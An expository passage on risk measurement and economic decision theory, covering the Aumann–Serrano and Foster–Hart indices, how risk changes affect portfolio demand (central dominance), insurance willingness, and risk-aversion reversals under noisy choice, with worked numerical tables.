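When refusing a gamble costs 0.4, taking it is equivalent to receiving 0.4 and then taking it. This raises the question of how an index should respond to a sure gain.

Aumann and Serrano object that variance, the standard deviation and the interquartile range stay the same when every outcome of a gamble rises by the same amount, although the new gamble is certain to pay more. Entropy, another measure in their list, depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for every gamble with three equally likely outcomes. Variance and the interquartile range also rank A and B differently. The interquartile range, which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles,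 is 8 for A and 0 for B, but B has a much higher variance.

Statisticians also order distributions by spread, regardless of location. According to Chateauneuf and colleagues, Bickel and Lehmann call one distribution more dispersed than another if the distance between any two of its percentiles is at least as large as the distance between the same percentiles of the other. This ordering doesn't rank A and B, because the distance between the 60th and 90th percentiles is larger for B, while the distance between the 25th and 75th is larger for A.

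Adding a sure amount to a position lowers capital measures such as expected shortfall by exactly that amount. This property is one of the five axioms that Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed in 1999 for coherent measures of risk. It suits a regulator who wants to know how much cash would make a position acceptable. Aumann and Serrano's index satisfies the axioms on scaling and on adding gambles, but not this one, and every coherent measure violates duality.

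Adding a sure amount to a gamble can lower its Aumann–Serrano index and its Foster–Hart measure by much more than that amount. Adding the same sure amount to two gambles can therefore reverse the order in which either measure ranks them.

| Sure amount added to both | Aumann–Serrano: A | Aumann–Serrano: B | Foster–Hart: A | Foster–Hart: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 10.4 | 14.1 | 10.3 | 10.8 |
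| 0 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| +0.3 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 3.1 |

Both indices rank A as riskier when 0.3 is added and B as riskier when 0.25 is subtracted. In every row, variance ranks B as riskier and expected shortfall over the worst half of cases ranks A as riskier.

The Aumann–Serrano ranking of A and B reverses when the sure amount reaches 0.273. An exponential agent with α = 0.171 is indifferent between A and B and would pay this amount to avoid either one. Any index that satisfies duality and scales with the stakes reverses at the same point, so no index can satisfy duality and also rank gambles independently of the starting point.

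The starting point for measuring gains and losses is often a convention. If cash earns 0.25 while the gamble runs, an analyst could measure A and B against current wealth or against wealth plus interest, and the Foster–Hart measure ranks the two gambles differently under the two starting points. The agents' choices between A and B don't depend on the starting point, because their final wealth is the same either way. Stochastic dominance doesn't depend on it either.

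Hart regards taking the starting point into account as an advantage, because it makes it possible to rank a gamble against its own double, which stochastic dominance cannot do. This is convincing when people can keep their current wealth, since accepting or rejecting a gamble only has meaning relative to an alternative. It is less convincing for a fund whose alternative might be cash, government bonds or an inflation-linked asset. A regulator who prefers the Aumann–Serrano index should hesitate if nobody can say which alternative applies. Variance is a good measure for comparing investments with equal averages, but a regulator who prefers it needs something else to decide whether a single investment is acceptable.

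### How much to hold

Aumann and Serrano quote James Tobin, who defended the use of mean and variance in 1969 by saying that its critics "owe us more than demonstrations that it rests on restrictive assumptions". Tobin wanted them to show that a more general approach could predict how behaviour changes when circumstances change. The obvious test is whether it can predict how much of a risky asset an investor holds after the asset becomes riskier.

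According to Chateauneuf and colleagues, *Increasing risk II* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1971) showed that a mean-preserving spread makes a risk-averse investor's best portfolio less valuable, but doesn't always reduce the amount they put into the risky asset.

Gambles A and A′ show why. Suppose an investor can take any number of units of one of them and has a target gain of 30. Each unit of money adds 1 to utility up to that target and 0.5 beyond it. This utility function is concave, so the investor is risk-averse. The table gives the gambles' average utility.

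| Units held | 4 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4.5 |
| A′ | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 4.5 |

The investor never does better with A′ than with the same number of units of A, as dominance requires. But the best number of units is 6 for A and 10 for A′. With 6 units of A, a win pays exactly the target of 30, and further units would risk more losses for gains that count only half. With 6 units of A′, the smaller win pays only 18, so an extra unit would bring the investor closer to the target in that case, which is enough to justify buying more.

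In general, an investor with wealth w who holds n units has chosen the best amount when

average of x × u′(w + nx) = 0

where x is the outcome of one unit. The choice depends on what another unit adds, while the preference between A and A′ depends on the total utility of each. A spread lowers the average of u because u is concave, but the function x × u′(w + nx) need not be concave.

A logarithmic investor with a wealth of 60 holds 4 units of A and about 3.8 of A′, while an investor with a target holds more of A′ than of A. Because the two disagree about which asset to hold more of, no index can be consistent with the amounts that all risk-averse agents hold, even for a pair of gambles that stochastic dominance ranks.

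A pension fund that has promised fixed benefits is an investor with a target, and money beyond what it owes may be worth much less to it. For an investor with constant relative risk aversion γ above 1, however, the function is concave as long as no possible gain exceeds 2w/(γ − 1). With γ = 3, a spread can increase the holding only if the investor might more than double their wealth, which is rare for a diversified investor over a year. Data on how pension funds respond when an asset becomes more volatile would show which description fits them.

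### Changes that make every investor hold less

Rothschild and Stiglitz also looked for a condition on the asset that would make all risk-averse investors reduce their holdings. For each threshold, we multiply every outcome up to that threshold by its probability and add up the results. Their condition was that this total is never higher for the new asset than for the old one.

| Threshold | −3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
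|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total for A | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Total for A′ | −1.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 1 |

Each total is the benefit of another unit to a debtor who values money only up to the threshold. A′ fails at a threshold of 3, where its total is higher than A's.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, contrary to what Rothschild and Stiglitz claimed. Gollier and Kimball trace the error to confusing two kinds of comparison. The condition makes another unit less valuable to every risk-averse agent, including those who would never have held that amount of the old asset, but it only needs to do so for investors who already held the amount they wanted.

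Gollier found the exact condition, called central dominance, in 1995. There must be a number m such that, at every threshold, the new asset's total is at most m times the old asset's. The factor m is needed because diluting an asset, so that it pays nothing some of the time, scales all its totals without changing how many units anyone wants. A′ fails this test too, because the threshold of 3 requires m to be at most 0.5 and the threshold of 7 requires it to be at least 1.

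*Increases in risk and demand for risky asset* (Chateauneuf and Lakhnati, 2005) gives an example in which no risk-averse investor holds more of a new asset than of the old one, even though the new asset has a higher average. The old asset loses 1 or gains 1 with probability 1/4 each, and gains 3 with probability 1/2, for an average of 1.5. The new one loses 1, gains 1 or gains 5 with equal probability, for an average of 1.67. Stochastic dominance doesn't rank the old asset above the new one, because the old one has the lower average. Dominance is therefore not necessary for everyone to hold less, and it isn't sufficient either.

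Investors may hold less of an asset after it improves, even if they all welcome the improvement. Eeckhoudt and Gollier, in *Demand for Risky Assets and Stochastic Dominance*, credit this observation to Fishburn and Porter in 1976. If A's gain rises to 5.5, the investor with a target of 30 needs only 5.45 units to reach it, so they hold fewer than before.

Several simpler conditions guarantee the expected response. Meyer and Ormiston require the spread to move probability only to points outside the original range of outcomes. Replacing A with an even chance of losing 5 or gaining 7 meets this condition, and the investor with a target then holds 4.3 units instead of 6. Dionne and Gollier's condition allows spreads that make losses worse and gains larger. Chateauneuf and Lakhnati show that both are special cases of a broader class of spreads, all of which satisfy central dominance with m = 1.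 Their 2015 paper, *Increases in risk and demand for a risky asset*, also shows that central dominance with m = 1 always implies second-order stochastic dominance.

*Demand for risky financial assets* gives a condition on improvements that covers every investor who likes money, risk-averse or not. The ratio of an outcome's probability under the better asset to its probability under the worse one must rise with the outcome. Raising A's chance of winning from 50% to 60% meets this condition.

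Central dominance applies at one interest rate, because the outcomes are gains over what a safe asset would pay. Landsberger and Meilijson (1993), in *Mean-preserving Portfolio Dominance*, looked for a condition on assets with equal averages that would hold at every interest rate. Gollier (1997), in *A Note on Portfolio Dominance*, showed that theirs was necessary but not sufficient, and supplied the exact one. In Gollier and Kimball's restatement, the new asset must have the lower value, or the same one, of

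average of x × u′(w + x) / average of u′(w + x)

for every risk-averse utility function and every w. The even chance of losing 5 or gaining 7 passes this test against A. As with contingent comparisons, it is enough to check mixtures of two debtors.

The same ratio gives the price of an asset in an economy of identical investors. Gollier and Schlesinger (2001), in *Changes in Risk and Asset Prices*, explain that a riskier asset need not be cheaper, because its price reflects what investors would pay for slightly more of it, not what they would pay to keep all of it. Suppose every investor has the target of 30 and already owns 8 units. If the units are A, investors want fewer, and the price at which they are willing to hold all 8 is −0.33. If the units are A′, that price is +0.14. Market prices therefore can't serve as a shared measure of risk either.

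These results are a reason to doubt that one ranking can guide both the choice of an asset and the size of the holding. They are weaker evidence that stochastic dominance is useless for portfolios, because the counterexamples depend heavily on targets or very large gains.

### When the more cautious person acts less cautiously

A similar problem affects insurance. A more risk-averse person will pay at least as much as a less risk-averse person for full insurance, but may pay less for partial insurance, a result of Stephen Ross's that Chateauneuf and colleagues cite. Suppose an insurer offers to turn A′ into A by removing the uncertainty about the size of the gain. An exponential agent with α = 0.1 would pay 0.062, while a more risk-averse one with α = 1 would pay only 0.0009, because the insurance doesn't cover the loss of 3.

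Insurance that never widens the gap between any two percentiles avoids the problem. The two agents would pay 0.92 and 2.00 to turn an even chance of losing 5 or gaining 7 into A.

Small differences in value matter more once we allow for mistakes. The theory so far assumes that people always choose the option they prefer, but in experiments the same person often chooses differently when the question comes up again. Economists usually assume that the probability of choosing X over Y is

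F(average utility of X − average utility of Y)

where F is an increasing function that equals 1/2 at zero. A larger difference in utility makes the better option more likely. Suppose the two exponential agents choose between A and A′ with the same logistic noise, with a scale of 0.05, and that each utility function has a slope of 1 at current wealth. The agent with α = 0.1 chooses A 77% of the time. The agent with α = 1, who is far more risk-averse, chooses it only 55% of the time.

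Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, call it a reversal when the more risk-averse person chooses the safer lottery less often. Their example has two people with constant relative risk aversion, with coefficients of 0.8 for Anne and 0.3 for Bob. Bob's choices are noisier, with a variance of 1 against Anne's 0.5. The table shows how often each chooses the sure amount in the model.

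| Sure amount, or an even chance of | Anne | Bob | Anne, stakes tripled | Bob, stakes tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8, or $4 and $12 | 60% | 57% | 62% | 65% |
| $10, or $4 and $16 | 65% | 62% | 69% | 74% |
| $14, or $6 and $22 | 64% | 63% | 68% | 77% |

Anne is more cautious at the original stakes, but Bob is more cautious when the stakes are tripled. Multiplying the stakes by k multiplies the ratio of Bob's utility difference to Anne's by k^(0.8 − 0.3). Tripling them therefore multiplies the ratio by 1.73, which is enough to outweigh Bob's extra noise. For exponential utility, adding the same sure amount to both options also rescales this ratio.

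Economists already knew that reversals occur when everyone has the same noise, and some had suggested estimating each person's noise separately. Sung and Wincelberg prove that this doesn't eliminate reversals. For any two people with different levels of constant absolute risk aversion, or of constant relative risk aversion, and any noise functions F with a positive slope at zero, some pair of lotteries produces a reversal.

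The proof replaces the risky lottery with a mixture of the two lotteries that gives the risky one only a small probability. This shrinks both people's utility differences by the same factor, until each choice probability is close to a half and the only feature of F that matters is its slope at zero. The slopes are fixed, but the ratio of the utility differences can be as large as we like, so Bob eventually chooses the safer option more often.

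Their main theorem allows the noise to vary continuously with the options as well. Reversals are then unavoidable exactly when the ratio u″(Bob)/u″(Anne) has no upper limit over the possible levels of wealth. Applying the noise to certainty equivalents instead of utilities doesn't remove the reversals.

Some utility functions avoid the problem, including mixtures of two exponential or two power functions, and functions for which the reciprocal of absolute risk aversion rises linearly with wealth, at the same rate for everyone. Reversals are still possible with these functions, since a very careless person may choose badly, but they are not inevitable.

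Another approach is to assume that a person's risk aversion varies randomly from one choice to the next. This prevents reversals between options that stochastic dominance ranks, but only because it implies that nobody ever chooses the dominated option.

Noise doesn't change the order of A and A′, since every risk-averse agent in these models still chooses A more than half of the time. But it matters when an adviser applies the Aumann–Serrano index, because the adviser has to estimate the client's risk aversion and compare it with the gamble's cut-off. An adviser who saw only the tripled choices in the table and used the usual model would conclude that Bob is the more risk-tolerant client, even though he chose the safe option more often.

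The available evidence counts against the models that require reversals. Sung and Wincelberg cite a 2017 study by Bruner in which more risk-averse people chose the dominated option less often. An adviser who relies on exponential or power utility should reconsider if clients' estimated risk aversion changes with the size of the stakes. But if the more cautious clients became the less cautious ones whenever the stakes rose, that would be a reason to keep those functions.
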